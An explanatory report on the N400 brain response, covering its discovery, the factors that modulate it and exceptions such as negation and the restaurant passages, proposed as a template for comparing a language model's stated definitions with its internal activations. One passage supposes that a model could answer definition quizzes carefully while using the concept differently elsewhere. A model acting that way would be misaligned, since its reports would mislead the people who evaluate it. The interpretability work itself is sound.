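# The N400 as a model for testing whether an AI system's internal concepts match its stated ones

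## The N400 and the idea of testing a language model the same way

The N400 is the human brain's response to words and other meaningful stimuli. Electrodes on the scalp record it as a dip in voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after the stimulus appears, and the dip is deeper when a word fits badly with what came before it. Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard, of the University of California, San Diego, reported it in 1980. Researchers have since used it in more than 1,000 studies, on subjects ranging from sentence comprehension and memory to gestures and developmental disorders (Beres, 2017, *Time is of the Essence*).

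The N400 is useful partly because it arises while a person reads, without their having to answer a question, so it can measure how well a word fits without relying on what the person chooses to report. A similar measure would be useful for large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A user can ask a model what it means by a word, but the answer is also generated text and may not match how the model handles the word elsewhere. The proposal is to present the model with fitting and ill-fitting uses of the word, measure the contrast inside the model, and compare the result with the definition it gave. No published study seems to have run the whole test, though some of its parts exist in work on human readers and others in work on language models.

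### From scalp voltage to a brain response

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage differences between points on the scalp. The voltages come from large groups of pyramidal cells, a type of neuron. When one neuron signals to another, charged particles flow across the receiving cell's membrane and leave the fluid outside it slightly more positive or negative for up to 200 milliseconds. The effect of a single cell is far too small to detect at the scalp, but when many neighbouring cells with the same orientation receive signals at the same moment, an electrode above them registers the sum. Neurons also fire spikes, but these last only about a millisecond, which Beres explains is too brief for scalp electrodes to detect. Experimenters usually fit 32, 64 or 128 electrodes at standard positions. The three that matter here are on the midline, with Fz at the front of the head, Cz at the crown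 and Pz a little further back.

The raw recording is of little use to someone who wants to know how the brain responded to one word, because ongoing activity that has nothing to do with the word swamps the response. The remedy is averaging. The experimenter presents many words of the same kind, cuts out the stretch of recording that follows each one, lines the stretches up at the moment the word appeared, and takes the mean. Each presentation is a trial. If the voltage on trial *i* at time *t* is

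*x*ᵢ(*t*) = *s*(*t*) + *n*ᵢ(*t*),

where *s* is the response common to all trials and *n*ᵢ is everything else, then the average over trials is *s*(*t*) plus the average of the *n*ᵢ(*t*). Activity with no fixed relation to the word is positive about as often as it is negative, so its average shrinks, roughly with the square root of the number of trials. Four times as many trials halve it. What remains is the event-related potential, or ERP. It is a wavy line, and researchers name its peaks, or components, by their direction and approximate time: a P300 is a positive peak at around 300 milliseconds, an N400 a negative one at around 400.

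An ERP captures only the activity of populations of neurons that are active together and suitably arranged, so much of what the brain does with a word probably leaves no trace in it. Mankowitz (2023), in *Category Mistakes Electrified*, also points out that researchers have to assume a lot to infer a mental process from the waveform. They generally take a difference in amplitude to mean more or less of one process, and a difference in polarity or scalp position to mean a different process. They also tend to assume that one kind of neural process corresponds to one kind of mental process. Mankowitz finds these assumptions reasonable but open to doubt, and thinks data are unlikely to settle them.

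### The 1980 experiment

By the late 1970s psychologists knew that a surprising stimulus usually produces a positive brain wave called the P300. In *Reading Senseless Sentences*, Kutas and Hillyard (1980) studied the response to a word that makes no sense in its sentence. The existing evidence gave them reason to expect a P300.

Each participant read 160 seven-word sentences. After a row of Xs, the words of each sentence appeared one per second, each for a tenth of a second. Participants were told only to read silently so that they could answer questions about the sentences at the end. In the first experiment, with 11 participants, a random quarter of the sentences ended in a word that was grammatical but moderately odd, as in "He took a sip from the waterfall". In the second, with 12 new participants, that quarter ended in a strongly odd word, as in "He took a sip from the transmitter" or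 "He spread the warm bread with socks". On a scale from 1 (expected) to 7 (totally unexpected), normal endings were rated 1.39 on average, moderately odd ones 6.28 and strongly odd ones 6.96.

Later accounts often give the example "I take my coffee with cream and dog", which Beres lists among the study's sentences. Almost the same fragment appears in the 1980 article with its ending left blank to illustrate expectation, since most people who know English would fill in "sugar".

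The odd words produced a negative wave instead of the expected positive one. It began at about 250 milliseconds, peaked at about 400, and was larger for strongly odd endings than for moderately odd ones at all three electrodes. To isolate it, Kutas and Hillyard subtracted the average response to normal endings from the average response to odd ones. In the second experiment, the difference was negative in the N400 range for all 12 participants, and the average dip reached 9.24 microvolts (µV, millionths of a volt) at Pz.

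A third experiment ruled out the simplest explanation, that any unusual event at the end of a sentence would produce an N400. All the sentences made sense, but a quarter of the final words appeared in letters about three times the normal height. Nine participants read them, and the large words typically produced a series of late positive waves, as earlier research on surprise would have predicted. In a follow-up, Kutas and Hillyard mixed the two kinds of unusual word in one series. Words that were odd in meaning still produced the N400, large words still produced the positive waves, and words that were both odd and large produced both responses.

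The N400 is related to meaning in particular. Kutas and Hillyard (1983), in *Event-related brain potentials to grammatical errors and semantic anomalies*, added evidence for this by inserting semantic and grammatical errors into whole prose passages. Words with the wrong meaning produced a large N400, while grammatical errors produced smaller and less consistent responses with a different distribution over the scalp. Later researchers found that grammatical anomalies often produce a positive wave at around 600 milliseconds, called the P600.

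The 1980 article suggested that the N400 might reflect the reader going back over a senseless word to try again to make sense of it, but acknowledged that it was not yet clear which part of the reaction was being measured. Researchers still disagree about this. The main proposals are that the N400 reflects retrieving the word's meaning from memory, combining that meaning with the context, or both.

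### What makes an N400 larger or smaller

Most words in a sentence evoke an N400, including words that fit, as Mankowitz notes. Nonsense, as in the waterfall and socks examples, makes it larger, but so do several milder things. In "The bill was due at the end of the hour", the last word makes sense but is less expected than "month", and it produces a larger N400. Kutas, Van Petten and Kluender write in *Psycholinguistics Electrified II (1994-2005)* that semantic anomalies are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for an N400.

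This is why researchers separate the N400, which is a component of the waveform, from the N400 effect, which is a difference between two conditions. The usual comparison is between incongruent words, which do not fit the meaning of the preceding context, and congruent words, which do. A common way to put a number on it is to average the voltage over a fixed stretch of time at electrodes over the centre and back of the head. Five of the six datasets used in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude* take the mean from 300 to 500 milliseconds at four such electrodes. The effect is then

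N400 effect = mean voltage (incongruent) − mean voltage (congruent).

Suppose the two means are −2 µV and +3 µV. The effect is then −5 µV. It would also be −5 µV if the means were +1 µV and +6 µV, even though neither voltage is negative. Only the difference is evidence, so we can infer almost nothing from a single N400 about whether its word made sense.

The difference is informative only to the extent that the two conditions are otherwise alike, and many other factors affect the N400. Dijkstra, Farquhar and Desain (2019) collected the main ones in *The N400 for Brain Computer Interfacing*, which considers whether a computer could use the signal to infer what is on a person's mind. The table draws on their list and adds some examples.

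| What varies | Larger N400 | Smaller N400 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze probability (the share of people who complete the sentence with this word) | a word few people supply | a word most people supply |
| Association (how closely the word is related to words around it) | "lamp" after "tea" | "cup" after "tea" |
| Word frequency | a rare word, such as "parsimonious" | a common word, such as "house" |
| Concreteness | "house" | "justice" |
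| Repetition | first appearance | repeated appearance, especially soon after |
| Similar spellings | "mine", which resembles "mane" and "line" | a word with few lookalikes |

Association and sentence fit have separate rows in the table because a word can be closely related to the words around it and still make no sense where it stands. Both affect the N400, though to different degrees. Dijkstra and colleagues cite an experiment that measured both. At Pz, the difference between incongruent and congruent sentence endings was 5.2 µV, while the difference between unrelated and related words in pairs was 1.9 µV. At Cz, the figures were 3.4 and 1.8 µV. The 9.24 µV reported in 1980 is a peak value for grossly odd endings, so it isn't comparable with these differences. The sentence effect may be larger only because a sentence gives the reader more context than a single preceding word. Still, relatedness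 alone, without any sentence, produced an effect more than a third as large at Pz.

The factors also interact. Repetition shrinks the N400 considerably for rare words but little or not at all for common ones. The effect of frequency weakens as the sentence makes the word more predictable. The repetition effect persists even after 19 intervening words in a list, though a 15-minute break can make it almost undetectable. This is a problem for an experimenter who tests one word over and over, as anyone interested in a single concept will want to do.

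The N400 is sensitive to earlier sentences as well as the current one. Mankowitz describes an experiment by van Berkum and colleagues in which Jane has to wake her sister and brother at five in the morning. The sister has already washed, and the brother is even dressed. Jane then tells the brother that he was exceptionally "quick" or exceptionally "slow". Either word suits the last sentence on its own, but "slow" clashes with the story, and it produced an N400 effect with the same shape, timing and scalp distribution as the effect of a word that clashes within its own sentence. This is encouraging for testing concepts such as lying, because whether a statement was a lie depends on what the speaker knew and wanted, and it takes a story to establish that.

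Stories also help control for the other factors in the table. If the critical word is the same in both conditions and only the context before it changes, the effects of its frequency, concreteness and spelling cancel in the subtraction. The effects of association do not cancel, because the two contexts contain different words.

### The same measurement in a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word that might come next. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words.) In training, the model processes enormous amounts of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal settings to raise the probability of the words that actually come next. Chatbots then go through further training that shapes how they answer.

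Next-word probability gives the closest counterpart to cloze probability, and researchers usually express it as surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding text).

Suppose a model gives "sugar" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" a probability of 0.00001 as the next word after "I take my coffee with cream and" (the figures are invented, but their order of magnitude is plausible). Surprisal rises by one bit each time the probability halves, so the surprisal of "sugar" is −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit, and that of "dog" is −log₂ 0.00001, or about 16.6 bits.

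Surprisal can rank two endings that nobody would supply when asked to complete a sentence, because a model assigns a nonzero probability to every word. Hardly anyone would end "He took a sip from the" with "waterfall" or "transmitter", so both presumably have a cloze probability of about zero. But readers in the 1980 study showed a larger N400 to endings like "transmitter" than to endings like "waterfall".

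Surprisal is calculated from the model's output probabilities, but researchers can also inspect the steps that produce those probabilities. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a series of layers, often several dozen, each of which updates a token's numbers using the tokens before it. These numbers are the model's activations, and the activations of one layer form that layer's hidden state. A final step turns the last layer's result into next-word probabilities.

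Recordings of a model's activations are far better than EEG because they are complete, while EEG loses some of the brain's signal on the way to the scalp. The same text put through the same model also gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences, so an experimenter doesn't need to repeat a sentence to average out noise. Averaging over many distinct sentences, or items, is still necessary because a single sentence may have peculiarities that affect the result but have nothing to do with the question.

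What a model lacks is a ready-made N400. Its activations run to thousands of numbers per token per layer, and none of them comes with a label. One possibility is to measure how far the hidden state moves when a new word arrives. Rabovsky, Hansen and McClelland, in *I like coffee with cream and dog?*, took this route with an artificial neural network built to simulate the human response: their counterpart of the N400 is the change that a word causes in the network's internal representation of meaning. Another possibility is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read some property from the activations. To build one for incongruence, a researcher collects sentences with fitting and ill-fitting endings, records the hidden state **h** at the final word, and fits a set of weights **w** and a constant *b* so that the score

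*z* = **w** · **h** + *b*

comes out positive for ill-fitting endings and negative for fitting ones. The check is whether the score also sorts sentences that played no part in the fitting.

If a probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two groups, but we don't yet know what that information is. If the ill-fitting endings were mostly rare words, for example, a probe could do well by detecting rarity. Any of the factors in the table that affect the human N400 could also confound a probe's results. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information to produce its answers.

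### Stated and internal concepts

Suppose someone asks a model what a lie is, and it replies that a lie is a false statement made in order to mislead. This is its stated concept. The model then reads a story in which a woman misreads her calendar and tells a colleague that a meeting starts at three, when it starts at two. By the model's own definition, she made a mistake and did not lie. But suppose the model treats her statement as a lie, and does the same across many such stories, whatever the speaker believed. Its internal concept, meaning the distinction that its activations and its uses of the term in fact follow, is then the one between true and false statements, regardless of intent.

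This kind of gap can exist without any deceit. People often struggle to define words they use easily, and a model has read many dictionary entries, so it can reproduce a good definition even if nothing else it does depends on that definition. The gap still matters, because a developer who checks such a model's definition of a lie, finds it sound, and tells the model to report every lie will get reports about people who were merely wrong.

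In this example, anyone who asks about enough stories will notice the pattern without looking inside the model. An internal measurement is useful when a model's answers about particular stories are unreliable evidence. For instance, training may have taught a model to respond carefully whenever a question looks like a quiz about definitions, without changing how it handles the word during other tasks.

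### The inference, step by step

The reasoning behind the proposed test has three steps:

1. A word that does not fit its context produces a measurable difference inside the model, compared with a word that fits.
2. The size of that difference depends on the concept the model is using. Whether "lie" fits at the end of a story depends on what the model counts as a lie.
3. Therefore, if the differences across a set of stories contradict the definition the model gives, the model is using some other concept.

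Step 1 has been well established for human readers as a group since 1980. But a model is a single subject, so the fair comparison is with one reader. The section on detecting the N400 in one person covers how often the effect is visible in individuals. The report then compares surprisal with recorded N400s, which is relevant to how far findings about human readers apply to language models, a question that affects both steps 1 and 2. After that, the section on Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, describes a layer-by-layer test of step 1 inside a model.

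The argument depends most on step 2, which is also the easiest step to doubt. Suppose a model's internal concept of a lie matches its stated one and requires an intention to mislead. The word "lie" should then fit the calendar story badly. But the story contains a false statement, and "lie" often appears near false statements in ordinary text. That association alone could make the response to "lie" small, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model ignores intent. The next section tests step 2 on people, using sentences whose N400 follows association or expectancy even when truth or plausibility would predict the opposite. A later section tests the same step by altering a model's activations and checking whether its answers change, which brain recordings do not allow.

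Step 3 has a weakness even if the first two hold. For the model that calls every falsehood a lie, the prediction is no difference in how well "lie" fits after an honest mistake and after a deliberate deception, but a measurement that is too crude will also find no difference. To show that the measurement works, the test needs a comparison that should show a large difference under either concept, such as "lie" after a true statement made in good faith against "lie" after a deliberate deception. It also needs cases in which the right answer is known beforehand. The section on lie detectors includes some, from models for which researchers had independent evidence that they believed something other than what they said. The full set of stories is in the section on designing the test, and how much a positive result would prove is discussed in the last section.

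## Sentences where the N400 does not follow truth or plausibility

In many sentences, a false or implausible word produces a larger N400 than a true or plausible one. But experimenters have found sentences in which the true ending produces the larger N400, and others in which an implausible word produces no N400 effect, so a large N400 is not a reliable sign that the reader rejects the statement. In most of these cases, the response follows either association or expectancy (how likely the word is to come next given the whole context). These exceptions matter for step 2 of the proposed test, which assumes that the response to a word depends on the concept in use.

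### Negation

The best-known example comes from an experiment that Fischler and colleagues published in 1983. Participants read short statements about categories, some of them containing "not", and judged whether each was true. *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* summarises the results with these examples:

| Sentence | True? | N400 to the last word |
|---|---|---|
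| A bee is an insect | yes | smaller |
| A bee is a truck | no | larger |
| A bee is not an insect | no | smaller |
| A bee is not a truck | yes | larger |

*Dogs Cannot Bark* describes the same finding with a different animal. After "A robin is not a", the word "tree" produced a larger N400 than "bird", although "tree" makes the sentence true. Association explains this much better than disbelief does, because robins are closely associated with birds and only weakly with trees, and adding "not" doesn't change that. If a large N400 were a sign of disbelief, the result would mean that the participants thought a robin was a tree and not a bird.

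One explanation is that readers handle negation in two steps, first combining the content words and later applying the "not". *Exploring Modality Switching Effects in Negated Sentences* found a similar reversal and suggests that people who read that rice isn't black begin by considering something like "rice + black". The reversal doesn't seem to depend on having to judge truth. *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks* cites an experiment in which people responded faster to false negative sentences than to true ones, even though they only had to say whether a sentence had mentioned the two objects in a picture.

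But "A robin is not a tree" is also a strange thing to say, because people normally deny things that somebody might have believed. Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008) therefore varied whether the negation was natural as well as whether the sentence was true. A separate group rated how natural the negations were. The negation is natural in "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous", which is informative, but not in "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous", which is true but trivial. If readers always ignored the "not" at first, words that made the sentence true should produce a larger N400 than words that made it false, whether or not the negation was natural.

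In natural negations, false words produced a larger N400 than true words, just as they do in affirmative sentences. In trivial negations, true and false words produced similar responses. *Additional example sentences for Nieuwland & Kuperberg* includes a set that shows why the result for natural negations is hard to explain by association. Travelling in Baghdad "is very dangerous because of the war" is true, and the same sentence with "isn't" is false. "Dangerous" is equally related to Baghdad and war in both sentences, so a response driven by association alone could not change with the "not".

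Expectancy may reconcile the two experiments. Someone who has read "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very" has a good idea of what comes next, but "A robin is not a" gives almost none, because a robin is not so many things and the only word the context brings to mind is "bird". The University of Delaware's *Informative Use of Negation* describes a word-learning experiment that fits this explanation. Participants guessed the meanings of invented words, and sentences such as "A crilge is not a fish" corrected wrong guesses. The negation was informative, but the N400 still did not change with it, and nothing in the sentence would let a reader anticipate "fish" in particular. If this explanation is right, "That was not a lie" would be a poor test sentence unless the story before it led the reader to expect a denial.

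### World knowledge

The N400 often does follow truth in affirmative sentences, which are simpler. In an experiment that Hagoort and colleagues published in 2004, Dutch participants read sentences that described Dutch trains as yellow, white or sour. People in the Netherlands know that the trains are yellow. "White" is false but makes sense, since a train could be white, while "sour" can't describe a train because of what the word means. *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences* reports that "white" produced a larger N400 than "yellow", and "sour" produced the largest. The response to the false word came no later than the response to the nonsensical one, and both words increased activity in the same part of the left frontal cortex.

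Facts about the world affect the N400 as quickly as word meanings do, which complicates its use as a test of concepts. A visitor who has never seen a Dutch train would find "white" as plausible as "yellow", so the N400 effect should shrink or vanish even though the visitor understands both words. Two readers' responses can therefore differ because their factual beliefs differ, even when their concepts are the same. The experiment could distinguish false words from senseless ones by the brain's rhythmic activity, which they changed at different frequencies, whereas the N400 itself varied only in size.

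The experiment also doesn't show that readers checked the sentence against the facts, since they may simply have expected "yellow". Hald, Steenbeek-Planting and Hagoort (2007), in *The interaction of discourse context and world knowledge in online sentence comprehension*, put short passages before sentences of this kind that could make a word more or less acceptable than it would be from general knowledge alone. Both the passage and general knowledge affected the size of the N400, and neither overrode the other.

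### A menu outside the restaurant

Sentences that call trains white differ from sentences that call them yellow in truth, expectancy and probably association. Delogu, Brouwer and Crocker (2019), in *Event-related potentials index lexical retrieval (N400) and integration (P600) during language comprehension*, tried to separate association from plausibility. They wrote 90 short German passages, each in three versions. In one passage, John entered the restaurant and before long opened the menu. In the second version he left the restaurant, and in the third he entered an apartment, but the sentence about the menu stayed the same. "Menu" is closely related to "restaurant" in both of the first two versions, but opening the menu makes little sense after John has left.

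Separate groups of people rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how related the critical word was to the place or activity and how plausible the passage was up to that word. Another group completed the passages, to measure cloze probability. The researchers then recorded EEG from 26 students and got usable data from 21. The voltages below are averages over the three midline electrodes.

| Version | Relatedness | Plausibility | Cloze probability | Voltage at 300–500 ms | Voltage at 800–1000 ms |
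|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entered the restaurant | 6.32 | 6.28 | 0.38 | 1.12 µV | 2.01 µV |
| Left the restaurant | 6.32 | 2.42 | 0.13 | 1.17 µV | 3.40 µV |
| Entered the apartment | 1.56 | 1.93 | 0.008 | −1.91 µV | 0.99 µV |

Compared with the sensible version, the apartment version produced an N400 effect of −3.03 µV. The version in which John had left the restaurant produced effectively no effect, with a difference of 0.05 µV in the opposite direction. Participants could still tell that something was wrong with this version, since they judged only 32% of these passages plausible, compared with 95% of the sensible ones and 8% of the apartment ones.

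Cloze probability doesn't explain the result any better than plausibility does. In a second completion test, which stopped the passage one word earlier, the three figures were 0.24, 0.05 and 0. The last two did not differ significantly, yet these were the two versions with very different N400s. The first two did differ, and their N400s were the same. Only the relatedness ratings line up with the brain response. (The section on how well language models predict the N400 returns to these passages with surprisal in place of cloze.)

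This result supports the concern about the calendar story in the previous section. "Lie" could produce a small N400 there just because the story contains a false statement, as "menu" did because the passage included a restaurant.

Delogu and colleagues' sensible and senseless restaurant passages differed by a single verb, and a reader might skim past "left" or mentally correct it. In a conference poster, *Does the N400 Also Reflect Semantic Integration?*, Lizar, Perfetti and colleagues (2025) tested passages that differed by several words. They kept a related word in the first sentence of every story and made the other words before the target as neutral as they could. The inconsistent stories did produce an N400 effect, together with a P600. This suggests that Delogu and colleagues' null result holds for subtle clashes and perhaps not for blatant ones, but it doesn't settle the matter, because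 longer differences between stories leave more room for stray associations.

Evidence from the same German group also suggests that association alone does not explain the N400. Aurnhammer, Delogu and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval (N400) and integration (P600) in expectation-based comprehension*, varied association and expectancy independently. Both affected the N400, but only expectancy affected the P600.

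### Reversed roles and the P600

Some sentences produce no N400 effect even though they are nonsense without any story around them. Delogu and colleagues describe an experiment by Hoeks and colleagues that used Dutch sentences such as "The javelin has the athletes thrown" (translated here in Dutch word order). Compared with the same word in the control sentence, "The javelin was by the athletes thrown", the final word "thrown" produced a P600 but no N400 effect. English sentences such as "For breakfast the eggs would eat" have given similar results.

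These findings surprised researchers, who had associated the P600 with grammar, because the sentences are grammatical. Some researchers propose that readers analyze the sentence in two ways at once. The first analysis combines the content words in the most plausible way (athletes throw javelins), which raises no problem, so there is no N400 effect. The second follows the grammar and produces a javelin that throws athletes. The conflict between the two makes the reader recheck the sentence, which shows up as a P600.

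Retrieval–Integration theory is a simpler proposal that needs only one analysis. In this theory, the N400 reflects the effort of retrieving a word's meaning from memory, and the P600 reflects the effort of working that meaning into an interpretation of the whole. "Javelin" and "athletes" make "thrown" easy to retrieve, regardless of which one the sentence says did the throwing. *The P600 as a continuous index of integration effort* (2023) defends the theory's account of the P600, which should grow gradually as a word becomes harder to integrate. The menu passages favour the theory over a purely plausibility-driven analysis. That analysis should have had difficulty with them, because no rearrangement of the words would make it sensible to open a menu after leaving. "Menu" after "left the restaurant" produced a late positive wave that emerged after about 700 milliseconds. It was clearest between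 800 and 1,000 milliseconds, when the voltage was 1.39 µV higher than in the sensible version. An experimenter who looked only at the N400 window would have missed this evidence that readers had noticed the problem.

The same theory has a difficulty with the apartment version. It should have produced a P600 as well, since a menu there is even harder to make sense of, and at the midline electrodes it did not. Delogu and colleagues suspect that the large N400 lasted long enough to hide it. Electrodes record the sum of everything that reaches them, so when the two components overlap in time,

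measured difference = N400 effect + P600 effect.

If an N400 effect of −2 µV and a P600 effect of +2 µV occur at the same moment, they cancel out and the recording shows no difference between conditions. The expected positive wave did appear at the very back of the head, which supports this explanation. *On the Proper Treatment of the N400 and P600 in Language Comprehension* (Brouwer and Crocker, 2017) treats overlap as a general problem in interpreting these components. Overlap can hide an N400 as easily as a P600, so defenders of other theories can appeal to it too, and finding no difference between two conditions is weak evidence that the brain treated them alike.

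### Statements that clash with a reader's convictions

In the experiments described so far, the sentences varied, while the readers presumably all had about the same knowledge. In *Right or Wrong?*, Van Berkum, Holleman and colleagues (2009) instead gave the same sentences to people who disagreed about them. This is closer to the proposed test, where the words stay the same and the question is how a particular subject understands them.

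The participants were 21 members of a strict Christian party in the Netherlands and 22 non-religious voters for parties with opposite views. All were men, because the Christian party admitted only men at the time. They filled in an attitude survey, shown one word at a time, while their EEG was recorded. A typical item was "I think euthanasia is an acceptable course of action", which also had a version with "unacceptable". The researchers compared each group's responses to words that contradicted its values and words that agreed with them. A word that contradicted one group's values agreed with the other's, so properties such as word length and frequency could not explain an effect found in both groups. Some control items put the same words before the issue, as in "I think it is acceptable that people consider euthanasia". Participants had nothing to disagree with yet when they read these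 words, and their brain responses did not differ.

In the critical items, words that clashed with the reader's values produced an N400 effect of −0.50 µV between 375 and 425 milliseconds, around electrode Pz. Positive waves of about the same size came before and after it. This analysis covered only statements with which participants strongly agreed or disagreed. When the researchers added the moderate answers, the N400 effect shrank to −0.32 µV. Both effects are small compared with the 1.9 µV difference between related and unrelated word pairs at the same electrode in the earlier comparison, though the tasks and time windows differed. A modest difference in word association could easily hide an effect of conviction.

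Van Berkum and colleagues consider three explanations. Readers' values may lead them to expect certain words. Readers may analyze an emotionally striking word more thoroughly. Or a person's judgment that something is good or bad may be part of what the concept means to them, so that a clash with their values is also a clash in meaning. Only the third explanation would mean that the N400 directly reflects someone's concept of euthanasia. *Task-dependent evaluative processing of moral and emotional content during comprehension* (Kunkel, Filik and colleagues, 2018) argues for something close to the first. A strict Christian who reads "In a bad marriage, divorce is an" will not expect "acceptable", and an unexpected word increases the N400 whatever the subject.

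They also describe an earlier experiment by their group, led by Leuthold, in which participants read stories about people doing ordinary or immoral things. Violations of world knowledge produced an N400 effect, but immoral acts instead produced a positive wave from about 320 milliseconds. The two results are compatible, because a reader can disapprove of a man who lies to give his friend an alibi and still find the sentence about it sensible. A survey item that starts with "I think" is different, since it presents an opinion as the reader's own.

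Later attempts have had mixed results. *Early EEG responses to pre-electoral survey items reflect political attitudes* found larger N400s to survey items that contradicted the reader's political attitudes. In *Assessing the value of event-related potentials (ERPs) as an implicit correlate*, Bruss, Marschall and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, then compared religious believers with non-believers in two experiments. The two groups' agree and disagree button presses matched their declared beliefs, but none of the predicted N400 differences appeared.

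*Comparing Brain Responses to Moral and Semantic Violations* (2026) helps explain how a study can miss such an effect. Its 33 participants read identical sentences, such as one about a driver speeding up, after contexts that made them immoral (children were crossing), implausible (the car had no fuel) or unremarkable. Neither kind of violation produced an N400 effect relative to the unremarkable version. Across individual items, however, the N400 grew by 0.12 µV per bit of surprisal. The implausible sentences averaged 5.7 bits more surprisal than the unremarkable ones, so the expected difference was about 0.7 µV. The measured difference was 0.38 µV in the same direction, with a margin of error that included both 0.7 and zero. A late positive wave may also have partly cancelled the N400, as the paper suggests, but an effect of 0.7 µV is easy to miss with 30 sentences per condition.

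Agreement and disagreement may leave clearer traces elsewhere in the recording. *Predicting Participants' Attitudes from Patterns* (2021) trained a classifier on the whole pattern of EEG recorded while people read statements such as "Wars are acceptable". The classifier could predict their yes or no from 180 milliseconds after the decisive word. This method is closer to a probe on a model's activations than to an N400 measurement. Like a probe, the classifier may be detecting something correlated with the answer, such as how emotional the reader feels, rather than the answer itself.

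### What the N400 might measure

The theories of the N400 differ in what they make of these cases, and none of them gets through the list untroubled.

If the N400 reflects the effort of retrieving a word's meaning, the results for the restaurant passages, javelins and robins are easy to explain. Natural negations are harder to explain this way, as are stories like the one about Jane's brother in van Berkum, Hagoort and Brown's *Semantic Integration in Sentences and Discourse* (1999), where "slow" clashed only with the earlier sentences. Supporters of the retrieval view reply that a word can be made easier to retrieve by the reader's interpretation of the story as well as by the individual words in it. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If the meaning of the story can make "quick" easier to retrieve, it is unclear why it did not make "menu" harder to retrieve once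 John had left.

The integration view, on which the N400 reflects the effort of combining the word with its context, has the opposite strengths. The sentences about Jane's brother and the Dutch trains are its best evidence. The restaurant example is the hardest for it to explain, unless the clash there was too subtle, as Lizar and colleagues suspect. A hybrid view holds that an early part of the N400 depends on how predictable the word is and a later part on how plausible it is. Delogu and colleagues point out that neither predictability nor plausibility matched their results.

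A third idea is that the N400 is a prediction error, the gap between what the reader anticipated and what arrived. This explains why its size varies smoothly with surprisal even among sensible words, and why "not" affects it only when the sentence makes the next word predictable. The restaurant example is a problem for this idea too, because "menu" was about three times as likely a completion when John entered the restaurant as when he left it. A defender could say that readers anticipate broad features of meaning more than particular words, and that a restaurant makes them anticipate restaurant-related things in either case. But then the N400 measures a crude kind of prediction that is not much different from association.

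Finally, the N400 may measure how much a word changes the reader's representation of what is going on. Rabovsky, Hansen and McClelland's network, from the previous section, works on this principle, and a single quantity in it reproduces many known N400 effects, including the small response to reversed roles. One would still expect "menu" to cause a considerable change when John has already left the restaurant. Perhaps readers at first recall only that the story involves a restaurant visit and overlook that the visit is over. Delogu and colleagues reject this explanation because the late positive wave shows that readers were aware of the problem. That objection seems too quick, because a wave that emerges after 700 milliseconds shows only that readers had noticed the problem by then, and they may not have understood it at 400 milliseconds.

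For step 2, the differences among these theories matter less than their broad agreement. Under all of them, a word's associations can reduce the N400, and the N400 does not measure whether a statement is true. They differ over how much the meaning of the whole sentence or story also contributes. A small response to "lie" after an honest mistake is therefore compatible with a correct concept of lying, particularly if only a single word in the story indicates whether the speaker was honest.

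### Reasoning back from a signal to its cause

Experimenters normally create a conflict of meaning and observe an N400 effect. The proposed test would instead involve inferring a conflict from an observed signal. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), called this reverse inference and complained of an "epidemic" of it in brain-scanning research. The inference is deductively invalid unless nothing else could produce the signal. Similarly, a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, since someone may have washed the street.

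It can still provide evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount. Let *C* be a real conflict between the word and the reader's concept, and *S* the signal. Then

P(*C* | *S*) = P(*S* | *C*) P(*C*) / [P(*S* | *C*) P(*C*) + P(*S* | not *C*) P(not *C*)].

Suppose that the signal appears in 90% of real conflicts, and also in 60% of cases where the word is merely unassociated with its context. Suppose too that these are the only two possibilities, and that before the measurement they seem equally likely. (The numbers are made up.) Then

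P(*C* | *S*) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6.

The signal appears in 90% of conflicts but also in 60% of merely unassociated cases, so observing it raises the probability of a conflict only from 50% to 60%. The ratio of these rates, 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, is the Bayes factor, by which the signal multiplies the odds of a conflict. If only one case in ten were a conflict, the same signal would raise the probability from 10% to about 14%. To get from even odds to 90%, the factor would have to be 9, so the signal could appear in no more than 10% of the merely unassociated cases. Repeating the measurement on more items won't achieve this if the same unwanted association affects all of them.

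Poldrack worked through an example using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe with a reputation as a language area, was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5%). The Bayes factor is 2.3, so if the odds that a comparison involves language start out even, activity in this area raises the probability to 69%. By a common convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence. The factor was higher for a narrower region, at 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide compared with 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. Poldrack advises looking for more selective signals and choosing tasks where there are already good grounds, such as behaviour, to expect the process in question. Experimenters can also make the N400 more selective by design, as Delogu and colleagues did when they held association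 constant.

Mahieux, de-Wit and colleagues (2024), in *The N400 effect captures nuances in implicit political preferences*, recorded EEG from 55 students in San Antonio around the time of the 2022 election for governor of Texas. The students read statements whose last word made them Republican or Democratic, for instance that the ownership of assault weapons needs to be "protected" or "restricted". Democratic voters had larger N400s to the Republican endings, as predicted. Committed Republicans showed no difference between the two endings. Participants' stated preferences predicted how they voted, but their N400s did not. Mahieux nevertheless told Dolan (2024), in *Brainwave patterns and politics*, that what some participants said about politics "diverged from what brain measures suggested were their deeply-held preferences", and that the Republicans appeared less aligned with their party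 than they claimed.

Hidden doubts among the Republicans are one possible explanation, and the proposed test would make the same kind of inference about a language model by comparing its stated position with an internal signal. But the N400 effect did not differ significantly between the two groups, so it isn't clear that there was a difference to explain. Some people also show no clear N400 effect even to plain nonsense, as the next section describes. And San Antonio is a Democratic enclave, where students of either party may have met the Democratic wording more often and so expected it more, even if they disagreed with it. Telling these explanations apart would require endings that both groups had met equally often, as well as some plainly nonsensical sentences to check that each student's N400 could be measured.

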